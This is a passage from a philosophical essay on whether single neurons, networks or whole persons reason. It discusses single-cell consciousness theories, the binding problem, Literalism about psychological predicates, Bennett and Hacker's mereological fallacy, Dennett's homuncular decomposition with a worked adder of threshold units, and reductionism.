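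In Sevush's theory, the cells must then pass on what they experience, but a single axon can carry only a few hundred bits per second. He proposes that each cell combines the shared pattern with other inputs that differ from cell to cell, so some cells fire and others stay silent. The set of cells that fire carries the content to the rest of the brain. The result is "a chorus of minds" that looks like a single mind from outside. In his example, 50 of 100 cells fire, and he puts the number of possible sets at 4 × 10¹². His formula actually gives about 10²⁹, so this part of his case is stronger than he realised.

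### Why nobody feels like a crowd

People do not feel that they are thousands of subjects, but Edwards and Somov argue that they would not feel this even if they were. A brain cannot represent how many of its cells are receiving the same pattern, so nothing in the pattern could mean that there is another "me" a few millimetres away. Separate people are not aware of one another's experiences either. Edwards adds that a cell may sense that it is the only "me" because other cells tell it so. Sevush similarly speculates that the cells lack self-awareness and take their sense of identity from feedback about the whole population.

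The reply depends on separating two kinds of unity. Edwards and Somov hold that a theory must explain why the contents of one experience belong together, but they regard the idea that a brain has only one experience at a time as merely an intuition. This answers the objection, but it also weakens introspection as evidence. If people would feel like a single subject however many subjects they contained, an opponent can ask why their feeling that colour and shape come together in one event deserves more trust. Sevush concedes that his theory becomes trivial if the unity within an experience is also an illusion, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues, with every fragment of the experience in a different neuron.

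Even if single cells have experiences, it does not follow that they answer questions or draw conclusions. Edwards and Somov attribute this work to a team of cells, because a single cell can only fire or not fire, whereas a person's answer may be "grandmother" or "maybe next Thursday". They compare the team to a formation of 160,000 marines dressed in black, each holding a white banner. When the commander asks who is president, every marine raises or lowers his banner as he has learnt to do for that question. An observer in a plane then sees the face of Joe Biden, a portrait that no single marine could have produced.

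So when the woman concludes that the shop is shut, thousands of her cells may each feel what it is like to conclude this, but it is the group that reaches the conclusion. Edwards also assigns usable memory and responsibility to the "colony" of cells as a whole. By Boghossian's standard, which ties reasoning to responsibility, that would make the colony the reasoner. In the 2016 paper, Edwards comes closer to attributing reasoning to a single cell, describing its inputs as "premises" from which it generates an output with a simple meaning of its own. On the modest reading, a cell that did this reliably in enough different cases would reason, at least a little, because of what it computes, whether or not it felt anything.

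### The binding problem

The binding problem in neuroscience is the question of how separate signals produce one experience. *How Subjects Can Emerge from Neurons* (LaRock and Jones, 2019) describes some of the evidence that makes it pressing. Damage to one visual area takes away colour vision, while damage to another takes away the ability to see motion. The areas that process an object's different features also work at different times, up to eighty milliseconds apart. Yet a person watching a red ball roll across the floor sees its colour and motion as belonging to a single object.

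A popular answer is synchrony, in which cells that respond to the same object fire in step, perhaps forty times a second, marking their signals as belonging together. Edwards and Somov object that firing in step can matter only where the signals also arrive in step, which is again in the dendrites of some cell.

A defender of networks can reply that James's tendon need not be a cell. When somebody says "red square", thousands of cells move the lips, tongue and chest, and signals about colour and shape jointly affect what is said even if no cell received all of them. Edwards answers in the 2016 paper that a thing has access only to its inputs, so an effect on the outside world cannot unify an experience. But this assumes that having an experience consists in receiving signals. Functionalists reject that assumption because they define a mental state by its role in the whole system, including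 what it makes the system do. I don't see how Edwards could establish it from the anatomy of neurons alone.

Irwin, in a review of Edwards and Somov's article, defends the usual view that consciousness is a process in a population of cells. He draws on the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that perceptions consist of "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that can combine in endless variety. Irwin argues that if every landscape, with its own trees, hills and clouds, needed a different neuron, a lifetime of landscapes would require more than the brain's 86 billion.

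That counts heavily against grandmother cells, but much less against Sevush, who does not tie each neuron to one content. On his account, a cell experiences whatever pattern is arriving at its dendrites, so the same cell can experience a landscape now and a printed page a second later. Irwin considers such reuse and asks how the brain would select a neuron for each new image. Sevush's account requires no selection, because many cells receive every pattern. Irwin also asks a harder question, which is whether one cell experiences the whole landscape or only the tree. Sevush cites recordings of prefrontal cells that respond to sight, sound and touch together, but grants that nobody has shown that any neuron receives everything an experience contains. Even if researchers found such cells, a network theorist could still treat them as useful members of an assembly, and Irwin suggests a compromise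 of this kind.

LaRock and Jones agree with Edwards that synchrony and synapses do not solve the binding problem, but they propose a solution larger than a single cell. In their account, a single subject emerges from the brain's electromagnetic field, binds the features of objects together and acts back on the neurons. Edwards and Somov deny that a field is unified in the relevant sense. They point out that when two people embrace, the potentials on two sides of one brain are no more unified than those in the two neighbouring heads. LaRock and Jones limit this problem by using local fields that extend along active circuits, and they cite evidence that such fields influence the firing of neurons. But the subject they propose has causal powers that do not reduce to those of the neurons, so their solution requires strong emergence and faces the difficulties of that view.

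The single-cell theory also has a binding problem, as James foresaw. Edwards and Somov allow that some signals may combine branch by branch, and a cell that combines its inputs in stages looks like a small network. Sevush speculates that quantum entanglement might unite events within part of a dendritic tree. Edwards and Somov reject entangled signals because signals that have to match carry less information. They suggest that the subject of experience is a vibration, similar to a sound wave, that extends through the tree, perhaps in the protein threads called microtubules, and responds to all the potentials at once.

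They admit that this is speculation. Irwin objects that all neurons have microtubules, and that there is no credible evidence that these directly affect a neuron's electrical activity. Edwards and Somov could accept the first point, since they distinguish the relevant cells by their inputs. The second objection is more damaging, because a vibration that doesn't affect firing couldn't affect what people say about their experiences. Folgerø and Johansson, reviewing the same article, question whether integrating information is enough for consciousness, and ask for predictions that would distinguish the theory from its rivals. One rival is global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain.

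### Whether neurons literally prefer

Neuroscientists often write that a cell "prefers" vertical bars or "predicts" a reward. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2014) argues that readers should take such statements literally unless there is evidence against doing so. She compares a report that four-month-old babies prefer to look at displays resembling human walking with a report that a certain type of neuron prefers inputs at a particular frequency. In her view, "prefer" refers to the same capacity in both. She later developed this position, which she calls Literalism, in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018).

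Figdor draws some of her support from linguistics. The meaning of a verb such as "pirouette" implies a particular kind of subject, so a planet pirouettes only metaphorically, whereas planets and dancers both literally rotate. Figdor argues that if psychological verbs applied only to people, they should be like "pirouette": narrow, rarely used, and metaphorical when applied to anything else. She finds that common psychological verbs behave more like "rotate".

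The rest of the support comes from mathematical models that scientists apply to people and to other things alike. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, examines one of them, the drift-diffusion model of choices between two options. Evidence is a number that starts at 0, drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, and wobbles randomly on the way. The choice occurs when the number reaches a threshold, a for the correct answer or −a for the wrong one. With random variation of standard size, the results are

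probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

average time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. Three cases show how the model works:

| Task | Drift v | Threshold a | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Hard, with more caution | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

In the model, a harder task makes choices slower and less accurate, and a higher threshold restores accuracy but takes more time. People and fruit flies both behave this way. In an experiment that Drayson describes, researchers trained flies to choose the stronger of two odours, and the flies did worse when the odours were more alike, as the model predicts. Physiologists use similar mathematics for a single neuron, whose voltage drifts and fluctuates until it reaches the threshold for firing. If a good fit shows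 that flies decide, it would seem to show that a neuron also decides whenever it fires.

Drayson denies that the drift-diffusion model's good fit shows even that flies make decisions. Equations for the flow of liquids also describe motorway traffic, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Scientists also didn't learn from the drift-diffusion model that people make decisions, because they assumed it when they built the model. Other models of human decision-making include steps such as setting a goal, recalling the options and choosing a rule for comparing them, and researchers have not applied these successfully to flies. Figdor replies that such models take an over-complicated human thinker as the standard for everyone. Drayson answers that the drift-diffusion model is just as human-centred, since it also began as a model of people. Figdor herself allows that if the model fitted a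 body of water, scientists would have legitimate reasons to deny that the water makes decisions. The mathematics alone therefore cannot settle whether something makes decisions, which also requires an account of what deciding involves.

Other critics object to the words themselves. Bennett and Hacker think psychological words make no sense when applied to neurons, and Searle regards such uses as metaphors. A less drastic view is that "prefers" has a separate technical sense in neuroscience, in which a cell prefers vertical bars if it fires fastest for them. One of Figdor's anonymous reviewers wrote that a human preference supports many further inferences, whereas a neuron's is just "a colorful redescription of the observed behavior". Figdor replies that this assumes, without proof, a particular meaning for the neuroscientists' reports.

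The example of babies makes the case less clear-cut than the reviewer suggests, because psychologists also measure a baby's preference by its behaviour, such as how long it looks at something. But they treat the looking as evidence of a preference that might also affect other behaviour, such as reaching or crying. Once a neuroscientist has described how fast a cell fires for each angle, the cell's "preference" seems to explain nothing further. This favours reading "prefers" in the technical sense, though the same may not hold for every psychological verb.

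Figdor argues verb by verb, so even if neurons literally have preferences, it would not follow that they literally reason. On a demanding reading, "reason" is like "pirouette" in that it applies only to a certain kind of subject, one who takes premises to support a conclusion. On a modest reading, it is more like "rotate", and whether it applies to a neuron depends on what the neuron can do with its inputs.

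## Whether only whole animals reason, or their parts do to a lesser degree

"Reason" may be like "pirouette", a word for something only a whole animal can do. If so, neurons don't reason, however much they can compute. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker think the word applies to neither neurons nor brains. Their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) collects statements in which neuroscientists describe the brain as if it were a person. In the examples listed in a review by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Francis Crick writes that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker object that such statements make no sense, which is a stronger charge than that they are false.

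Daniel Dennett agrees with Bennett and Hacker that only the whole person reasons in the full sense, but he thinks parts of her brain do something of the same kind to a lesser degree. Both sides therefore reject the unqualified claim that the network reasons. Bennett and Hacker think a network is the wrong sort of thing to reason, while Dennett thinks reasoning diminishes gradually from the person down to her smallest parts.

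### What a living animal can show

In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) hold that a person needs a brain to think, but that the person, not the brain, does the thinking. They trace this view to Aristotle, who remarked that calling the soul angry is like saying that the soul, rather than the man, weaves or builds. They also quote Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or to be blind.

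A more recent source is the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who in 1971 described a "homunculus fallacy", named after the Latin for "little man". Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that people commit it when they apply words that belong to human beings to things that are not sufficiently like them. In the fallacy's crudest form, a theorist explains sight by supposing that a little man inside the head watches pictures from the eyes. The little man's sight then needs explaining too, and putting a second little man inside the first only postpones the problem. Descartes warned his readers against imagining another pair of eyes in the brain, though he also suggested that the soul looks at the images there.

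Bennett and Hacker preferred the name "mereological fallacy", from mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They had noticed that neuroscientists would dismiss the little man as childish and then immediately ascribe thoughts to the brain. Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, concede that it is not strictly a fallacy, because misusing a word is not an argument. But it leads to bad arguments. Someone who argues that a woman's brain must have concluded that the shop was shut, because she concluded it, commits the fallacy of division.

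Bennett and Hacker compare the animal to a clock and an aeroplane. Keeping time is something a whole bracket clock does, not its fusee (the cone-shaped pulley that evens out the pull of the spring), and flying is something a whole aeroplane does, not its engines. Clocks and aeroplanes are entirely mechanical, so the point does not require thought to be non-physical in any way. Bennett and Hacker accept that some psychological words apply to parts of an animal, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

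These comparisons show that some properties belong only to wholes, but not that reasoning is one of them. They also don't settle how large the whole has to be. A clock still keeps time outside its case, and someone who thinks brains reason could say that the rest of the body is like the case. Bennett and Hacker therefore need a reason to say that only the whole living animal reasons, and they find one in how psychological words get their meaning.

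People learn to use a word such as "thinks" by learning what behaviour justifies using it, and in what circumstances. Bennett and Hacker call such behaviour a criterion. They argue that scientists could not have discovered the connection between thinking and its criteria by experiment, because they must already be able to tell when somebody is thinking before they can look for the brain processes involved. In the woman's case, the criteria include turning back, saying "it's Sunday" when asked why, and looking surprised if the shop door opens, none of which a neuron or a brain can do.

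A person can reach a conclusion in an armchair without acting on it. For something to be capable of reasoning, Bennett and Hacker require only that it make sense to describe it as behaving thoughtfully, which they think rules out chairs and oysters. John Searle accused them of confusing the evidence for a mental state with the state itself, as the behaviourists did. Humphries rejects this charge in *Do Brains Think?*, pointing out that someone can recite the alphabet silently and that Bennett and Hacker explicitly say an animal may be in pain without showing it.

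A harder objection to answer is that even if people learn a word from certain signs, the word may come to apply where those signs could never appear. People once recognised acids by their sour taste, but chemists now use the word for liquids that nobody could safely taste. Bennett and Hacker can reply that the chemists changed the concept and explained the new one. They allow neuroscientists to do the same. Balderas Rosas lists four ways a neuroscientist can escape the charge: using a word in a derived sense, extending it by analogy, giving the same word an unrelated meaning, or speaking figuratively.

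Bennett and Hacker warn that scientists may slip back into the ordinary sense without noticing. Lim's review of *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), a book that collects the debate, gives their example of the word "represents". The letters "dog" represent a dog because speakers follow a rule for using them. When a neuroscientist says that part of the visual cortex represents the surface of a tree, this should mean only that its activity has a regular causal connection with the surface. An argument that relies on both senses at once does not work.

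It is also unclear how far ordinary usage supports Bennett and Hacker. Keestra and Cowley (2011), in *Concepts*, agree that psychological words do not apply to parts of brains, but doubt that speakers agree enough about these words to fix a strict boundary between sense and nonsense. They cite Justin Sytsma's finding that many people apply "calculate" to computers, a use Bennett and Hacker regard as only a manner of speaking. Figdor, a Literalist who takes neuroscientists' reports at face value, argues in *The Nonsense View* (2018) that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards. If usage decides what makes sense, neuroscientists' usage is presumably relevant too. This makes it harder to dismiss "the brain reasons" as nonsense, but it is still fair to ask anyone who says it what they mean.

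### Simpler and simpler agents

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation for what people do. Personal-level explanations refer to people, their sensations and their activities, while subpersonal explanations refer to brains and events in the nervous system. Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction* traces this to a dispute over the psychology of the 1960s. Psychologists were explaining abilities, such as seeing depth, by dividing them into smaller tasks, such as telling inputs apart or evaluating information, and assigning each task to a subsystem. Critics complained that this applied psychological words to parts of people and explained intelligence by appealing to more intelligence.

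Dennett answered the second complaint in a passage from the 1970s that he quoted in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the work among imaginary agents that remember, evaluate or supervise, then divides each agent into smaller, less clever ones. The last agents need only enough intelligence "to pick the larger of two numbers when directed to", and a machine can replace them. An infinite regress would arise only if each agent were as clever as the one whose abilities it explained.

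Suppose that an agent in someone's head can add any two numbers from 0 to 99, such as 36 and 59. To explain its ability, we can replace it with three simpler agents, a clerk and two assistants. The clerk knows the procedure taught in schools, which is to start with the right-hand column, carry a 1 if necessary, and then do the left-hand column. The clerk cannot add, but each assistant handles one column and can add two digits and a carried 1 if there is one. An assistant has to deal with only 200 cases, because each digit has ten possible values and there is either a carried 1 or none.

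Five threshold units could replace each assistant. Each digit arrives on four input lines, which have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. For the digit 6, the lines for 4 and 2 are active, and for 9, the lines for 8 and 1. Another line, with a weight of 1, brings in any carried 1. All five units receive these inputs, and some also receive negative inputs from units above them in the table, which subtract what those units have already accounted for.

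| Unit | Weighted sum | Fires above | Right column: 6 + 9 | Left column: 3 + 5 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | Column total | 9.5 | 15, fires | 9, silent |
| Eight | Total, less 10 if Carry fires | 7.5 | 5, silent | 9, fires |
| Four | As for Eight, less 8 if Eight fires | 3.5 | 5, fires | 1, silent |
| Two | As for Four, less 4 if Four fires | 1.5 | 1, silent | 1, silent |
| One | As for Two, less 2 if Two fires | 0.5 | 1, fires | 1, fires |

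In the right-hand column, Four and One fire, which makes 5, and Carry sends a 1 to the left-hand column. There, Eight and One fire, which makes 9, so the answer is 95. The clerk is no longer needed either, because the connection from the right-hand Carry unit to the left-hand column does that job. The same ten units correctly add all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with the left-hand Carry unit supplying the 1 in answers of 100 or more.

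Each unit sums its inputs, but it doesn't need to know arithmetic to do so. The summing can be a purely physical process, like water from several jugs collecting in a tank until it reaches a mark. So the regress ends, at least for adding. The example is evidence that something can add without containing anything that already knows how to, but not that human brains add this way.

Dennett answered the complaint about applying psychological words to parts by arguing that the parts behave enough like the person for the same words to fit. An assistant gets 200 sums right, the whole device gets 10,000 right, and a person with pencil and paper can add numbers of any length. This looks like a difference of degree on the modest reading of reasoning.

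In *Personal and Sub-Personal*, Hornsby (2000) thinks Dennett was right in 1969 but later abandoned his own distinction. Physicists can also explain a gas's behaviour by describing its molecules, but in Hornsby's view nothing like this is possible for a person's reasons. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, your thought makes getting on reasonable, and no description of nerve signals would reveal that. Similarly, the table explains why the units produce 95, but you need arithmetic to see that 95 is correct.

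Dennett can accept the point about arithmetic, because he starts by describing the task and then asks which parts could carry it out. Drayson notes that the distinction between the two levels does not determine how they are related. A reader can therefore accept the distinction and side with either Hornsby or the later Dennett.

### Searle on where thinking happens

The American Philosophical Association invited Dennett and Searle to debate Bennett and Hacker. Searle argued that Bennett and Hacker's charge was misnamed. A brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so saying that brains think does not confuse a part with its whole. Humphries agrees but thinks this does not help Searle, because applying a word to the wrong category of thing is still a mistake.

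Bennett and Hacker reply that Jack's brain is as much a part of Jack as his legs are. They suggest it sounds odd to call it part of a person because "person" indicates a moral and legal status, which brains lack. Likewise, London was part of the United Kingdom when they wrote, although the United Kingdom was a member of the European Union and London was not. They also object to Searle's idea that human beings are embodied brains, because a person would then weigh about three pounds and be seven inches tall.

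Searle's more important argument distinguishes the brain as the thing that thinks from the brain as the place where thinking happens. He grants that it may be odd to say that a brain thinks. Perhaps only the whole person digests a meal, too, but digestion still takes place in the stomach and the rest of the digestive tract. In the same way, Searle says, thinking takes place in the brain.

Bennett and Hacker answer that the stomach really does digest food, whereas the brain does not think. We can see digestion by opening a stomach, but to see thinking we should watch someone play chess. In their view, the proper answer to "Where did you think of that?" is something like "in the library".

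This does not refute Searle. When a person digests lunch in the library, the digestion also takes place in the stomach, so naming the larger place doesn't rule out the smaller one. It also shows little that a surgeon sees no thoughts in an open brain, since nobody can see a computer adding by looking at its chips. But Searle's point doesn't show that the brain reasons. Even if reasoning took place entirely inside the woman's head, she could still be the one doing it.

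### What "sort of" believing explains

Dennett thought that Bennett and Hacker were repeating his own distinction from 1969. He had written, "I understand English, my brain doesn't", a line that Lim quotes. But he defended attributing beliefs to parts of the brain in a weaker sense. A young child may "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without fully grasping what a doctor is. Similarly, Dennett suggested, part of a person's brain may sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead.

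Dennett's main defence of treating parts of the brain as agents with information and tasks was that it works. Scientists who do so have found hypotheses to test and have broken baffling phenomena into parts they can understand. According to Lim, Dennett called treating the parts this way the "enabling move" that makes it possible to analyse the brain in cognitive terms.

Bennett and Hacker accept that a small child can partly believe that her father is a doctor. She meets some of the criteria for the belief if she says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. A child who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it shows that she thinks it is there, even if she says nothing. But no part of a brain can speak, point or walk, so none meets even one criterion. Bennett and Hacker therefore allow that a small child can believe something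 to a lesser degree than an adult, but deny that parts of a person can believe it to any degree.

They add that a brain is at least as similar to an ocean as its processes are to believing, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. This is a joke, but Dennett's position does have a gap here, because he has to say which similarities matter. On the modest reading of reasoning, getting the right result in many different cases is a relevant similarity between the column-adder and a person, while colour is not. On the demanding reading, the two have no relevant similarity, because nothing in the five units resembles taking premises to support a conclusion.

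Bennett and Hacker's other complaint is that "sort of" believing explains nothing. They ask how it would explain a person's remembering if the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, "sort of remembers" things for a while. They also ask whether a sort-of belief gives part of a brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

Bennett and Hacker's main example is patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. These patients behave strangely in experiments that show pictures to only one half. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that one half doesn't know what the other has seen, so the left half makes up its own account of what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker think that the only explanation so far is the cut fibres together with the different functions of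 the two halves, and that calling half a brain ignorant only redescribes the behaviour misleadingly.

The adding device supports part of this complaint. The finished explanation consists of weights and thresholds, and it doesn't need words such as "clerk". But describing the five units by their task is still useful. Someone who knows that they add a column can predict what they will do with 7 and 8 without working through the table, and can tell when one of them is broken. A list of weights contains the same information in a form that is much harder to use.

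Bennett and Hacker could accept "adds" here as a derived sense, but they would deny that it means a lesser degree of what people do. They hold that anyone who literally calculates has to grasp concepts and follow rules, so they deny that computers literally calculate. Dennett would say that grasping concepts and following rules can also be broken down into simpler abilities. Nobody has done this for the demanding kind of reasoning as completely as the table does for addition, so his claim that it can always be done is partly a prediction about future science.

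According to Balderas Rosas, Dennett faces a dilemma. If he applies psychological words to parts of the brain, he commits the mereological fallacy, and if he avoids them, he cannot use his method. She tries to resolve it by showing how two of his strategies fit together. In the intentional stance, one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the design stance, one divides the system into parts with simpler functions. In the adding example, the intentional stance was used to specify what the agents had to do, and the design stance was then used to replace them with units that needed no beliefs. Used this way, psychological words can guide the search for a mechanism without being literally true of its parts.

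### Neurons with their own concerns

Dennett originally expected the simplest agents to be neurons, or something close to them, but he had changed his mind by the time of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes him as saying that neurons play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles than the obedient clerks" he had imagined. He now thought that the truly mindless parts were inside neurons, such as the proteins that move things around in the cell. He saw a neuron as more like a single-celled organism, which has to find energy and repair itself, and which benefits from connecting with other cells and predicting their signals.

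This change does not restart the regress, which now ends in proteins. But Gessell and De Brigard see another problem. A psychologist who works downwards from a person might divide memory into parts that encode information and parts that retrieve it. A neuroscientist who works upwards from cells might find a network whose function is to predict whether some property P is present. P may not appear in the psychologist's account of memory, so the two accounts may never match. If they don't, it is hard to tell from a brain scan whether the active network is retrieving a memory or checking for P.

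A mismatch of this kind need not undermine the decomposition. A clerk who adds columns of figures may be thinking mainly about lunch, but an office's plan of work can leave that out and still be accurate, as long as the clerk gets the columns right. A neuron could likewise have its own concerns and reliably do a job in someone's reasoning. The more serious possibility is that the brain divides the work differently, so that no group of cells does any of the jobs on the psychologist's list. Gessell and De Brigard argue only that this may be so. If it is, the psychologist's list is wrong, though some other decomposition might still succeed.

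Their argument also matters for the idea that neurons reason to a lesser degree. If a neuron in the woman's head does predict its inputs, it predicts signals from other cells, not anything about bakers or Sundays. The neuron would then have a small mental life of its own, but this wouldn't be part of her reasoning about the shop.

### Adding one neuron at a time

If reasoning depends on having enough of the right parts, one can ask when there are enough. An ancient puzzle about heaps of sand suggests an argument that there never are:

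1. One neuron does not reason.
2. If a group of neurons does not reason, adding one more neuron does not make it reason.
3. So no group of neurons reasons, however large it is, and therefore no brain reasons.

The conclusion follows from the premises if one applies the second premise about 86 billion times. The argument can allow for the possibility that reasoning depends on how neurons are connected and not just on their number. If somebody assembled the woman's brain one cell at a time, putting each cell in its proper place with its proper connections, it would still seem absurd that the forty-billionth cell, say, should make the difference between reasoning and not reasoning.

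The adding device shows what is wrong with this impression. With none of its ten units working, it always outputs 0, which is correct only for 0 + 0. With just the five units of the right-hand column, it gets 55 sums right, those of single digits that total less than ten. With every unit except the right-hand Carry, it gets 5,500 right, and adding that last unit brings the total to 10,000. One unit can therefore make a large difference, but no particular unit turns a device that cannot add into one that can, unless somebody first decides how many correct answers are enough.

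The word "reasons" has no such exact standard, so the natural reply is that its boundary is vague. Some groups of neurons clearly do not reason, a normal adult brain clearly does (if brains can reason at all), and for some groups in between, neither answer is clearly right. On this view, the second premise is not true of every group, although nobody can name the group for which it fails. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this, and some hold that there is an exact boundary that nobody can discover. But the same puzzle arises for "heap", "bald" and "tall", and few people conclude from it that nobody is tall.

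Emergentists can give this reply because an emergent property can have a vague boundary. Dennett can go further and reject the first premise as too simple, because a neuron may sort of decide or predict, and adding more neurons in the right places produces something to which those words apply more fully.

Bennett and Hacker can accept the conclusion. In their view no brain reasons, and adding neurons to one will never produce something that can turn back on the way to a shop, though the woman herself does reason. But a similar puzzle arises for whole animals. A newborn baby cannot work out when a shop is shut, and one more day of growing up never seems to make the difference. Bennett and Hacker can reply that a child may meet some criteria for having a belief and not others, but then they also accept a vague boundary. Vagueness is therefore not a special problem for people who ascribe reasoning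 to brains.

A vague boundary also does not show that single neurons reason a little. No exact number of grains makes a heap of sand, yet a single grain is not a heap to a small degree. Each grain does have a small part of the heap's weight. If reasoning is like weight in this respect, each neuron does a little of it, but if it is like being a heap, neurons contribute to reasoning without doing any themselves.

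Even Dennett's view combines the two. His agents become less and less intelligent, until the series ends in mechanisms that, as Drayson explains, don't need to be ascribed mental states at all. In the 1970s he put neurons at or near the bottom of this series, but by 2017 he put the bottom inside neurons. So on his view, whether a neuron sort of reasons depends on how much it can do.

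## The reductionist objections to emergence

Reductionists object to calling a network's reasoning emergent because they think the word either adds no information or implies something false. Their objection differs from that of Bennett and Hacker, who object to saying that a network reasons.

### Whether "emergent" is only a label

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the first complaint in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), where he compares emergence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" may feel better informed but can make no new predictions about any mind. Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether the sentence loses any information. He adds that the usual definition covers everything larger than a quark, including market crashes.

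He doesn't object to saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics describes how.

The sentence "reasoning is an emergent property of neurons" has a little content even without a model. In an online discussion, *The Reality of Emergence*, one commenter points out that calling consciousness emergent means disagreeing with the many people who believe a soul produces it. The sentence also rules out the view that reasoning is just a sum, like mass. But this leaves a huge number of possibilities open, and it doesn't explain how the woman got from "Sunday" to "shut".

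A claim about organisation becomes informative when it specifies which connections matter and what would happen if they were different. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, illustrates this with simple circuits of four simulated cells. Cell x₁ excites x₂, y₁ and y₂, while x₂ inhibits y₁. The effect of removing x₂ depends on how the other cells are connected:

| Further connections | Effect on y₁ of removing x₂ |
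|---|---|
| None | It becomes more active |
| y₁ inhibits x₁ | Its activity rises and falls in a cycle |
| x₂ also inhibits y₂, and y₂ inhibits y₁ | It may not change at all |

In the last circuit, x₂ no longer inhibits y₁, but it also no longer inhibits y₂, which therefore inhibits y₁ more. An experimenter who expected a cycle and saw no change would have learnt that the proposed wiring was wrong. So claims about organisation can fail a test, as Yudkowsky asks of an explanation.

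Nobody has a model this definite for most human reasoning. Until someone does, calling reasoning "emergent" indicates what kind of explanation to look for but doesn't explain it. Yudkowsky could reasonably ask why anyone needs the word. The emergence argument doesn't need it, because the same claim can be stated as "the network reasons and none of its neurons does," which evidence about neurons could show to be false.

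### Explaining memory by molecules

The philosopher John Bickle thinks that neuroscientists can already explain some mental abilities directly by molecules and cells, without a separate account at the level of psychology or networks. In 1998 he developed a general theory of how one scientific theory reduces to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, he wanted to show when a reduction supports an identity, as with light and electromagnetic radiation, and when it eliminates something, as with phlogiston. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience: A Ruthlessly Reductive Account* (2003), he took his model of reduction from laboratory work, in which scientists change a molecule or a cell and see what happens to the animal's behaviour.

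His main example is memory consolidation, the process that turns a short-lived memory into a lasting one. Repeated signals can strengthen a synapse, an effect called long-term potentiation, but the strengthening lasts only if the cell makes new proteins. In outline, the signals raise the level of a small molecule, cyclic AMP, which activates an enzyme, PKA. PKA then activates CREB, a protein that switches on the genes the cell needs.

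In a 1994 experiment, researchers gave mice a shock in a particular box. Normal mice freeze when put back in it. Mice with a mutation that reduced their CREB froze normally half an hour after the shock but much less a day later. They could form the memory but not keep it, as the molecular account predicts. Bickle argues that once scientists have such an account, the psychological term "consolidation" no longer explains anything, although it helped them find the mechanism.

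This explains how a memory lasts, but not why it is a memory of that box. CREB does much the same thing in a cell whether the animal is learning about a shock or food. What the animal remembers depends on which synapses grow stronger and which cells they connect. In the woman's case, CREB presumably helped her remember that the baker closes on Sundays, but it would have helped her remember a false rule just as well. Bickle's example therefore shows that a single cell is important to memory, but not that the cell itself remembers.

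There are also gaps in the evidence. Parker quotes a review that acknowledged there was still no "definitive proof" that long-term potentiation underlies learning in behaving animals, but predicted that proof would come. He adds that removing a component can mislead an experimenter, because another component may compensate for its loss, or the change may disturb distant parts of the system. He also cites a calculation that it would take 2,000 years to characterise the connections in a system of 1,000 components that all interact, though he calls that assumption a straw man because real neurons don't all interact. These difficulties limit what anyone can currently explain from the cells up, but they don't show that such an explanation is impossible.

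### One ability in different materials

The traditional argument against reducing psychology to neuroscience appeals to multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam made it in 1967 and Jerry Fodor developed it in 1974. Putnam argued that if pain were identical with one kind of human brain state, an octopus without that kind of state could not be in pain. Functionalists instead define pain by its causes, such as tissue damage, and its effects, such as attempts to protect the injury. An octopus's very different nervous system might also have a state with those causes and effects.

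Addition is a less disputed example. The ten threshold units that add two-digit numbers could be cells or transistors, and a clerk with two assistants could do the same addition on paper. Describing how the transistors work would not explain what the three systems have in common.

Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis replied that a reduction can be local. Perhaps pain is one physical property in humans and another in octopuses, just as temperature has one physical basis in a gas and another in a solid. A neuroscientist could then reduce human reasoning to human brain states and treat other reasoners separately. The drawback, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, is that pain is no longer a single natural kind.

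Kim accepted this consequence. *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block, 2003) quotes his example of a supposed law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Kim asked why, if scientists confirmed this in humans, anyone should expect it to hold for Martians with differently wired brains. "Pain" might be like "jade", a single name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

Block answers that different materials sometimes obey the same law for the same reason. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but a rigid body made of either obeys the same laws of motion until it bends or breaks. How it bends or breaks depends on the material.

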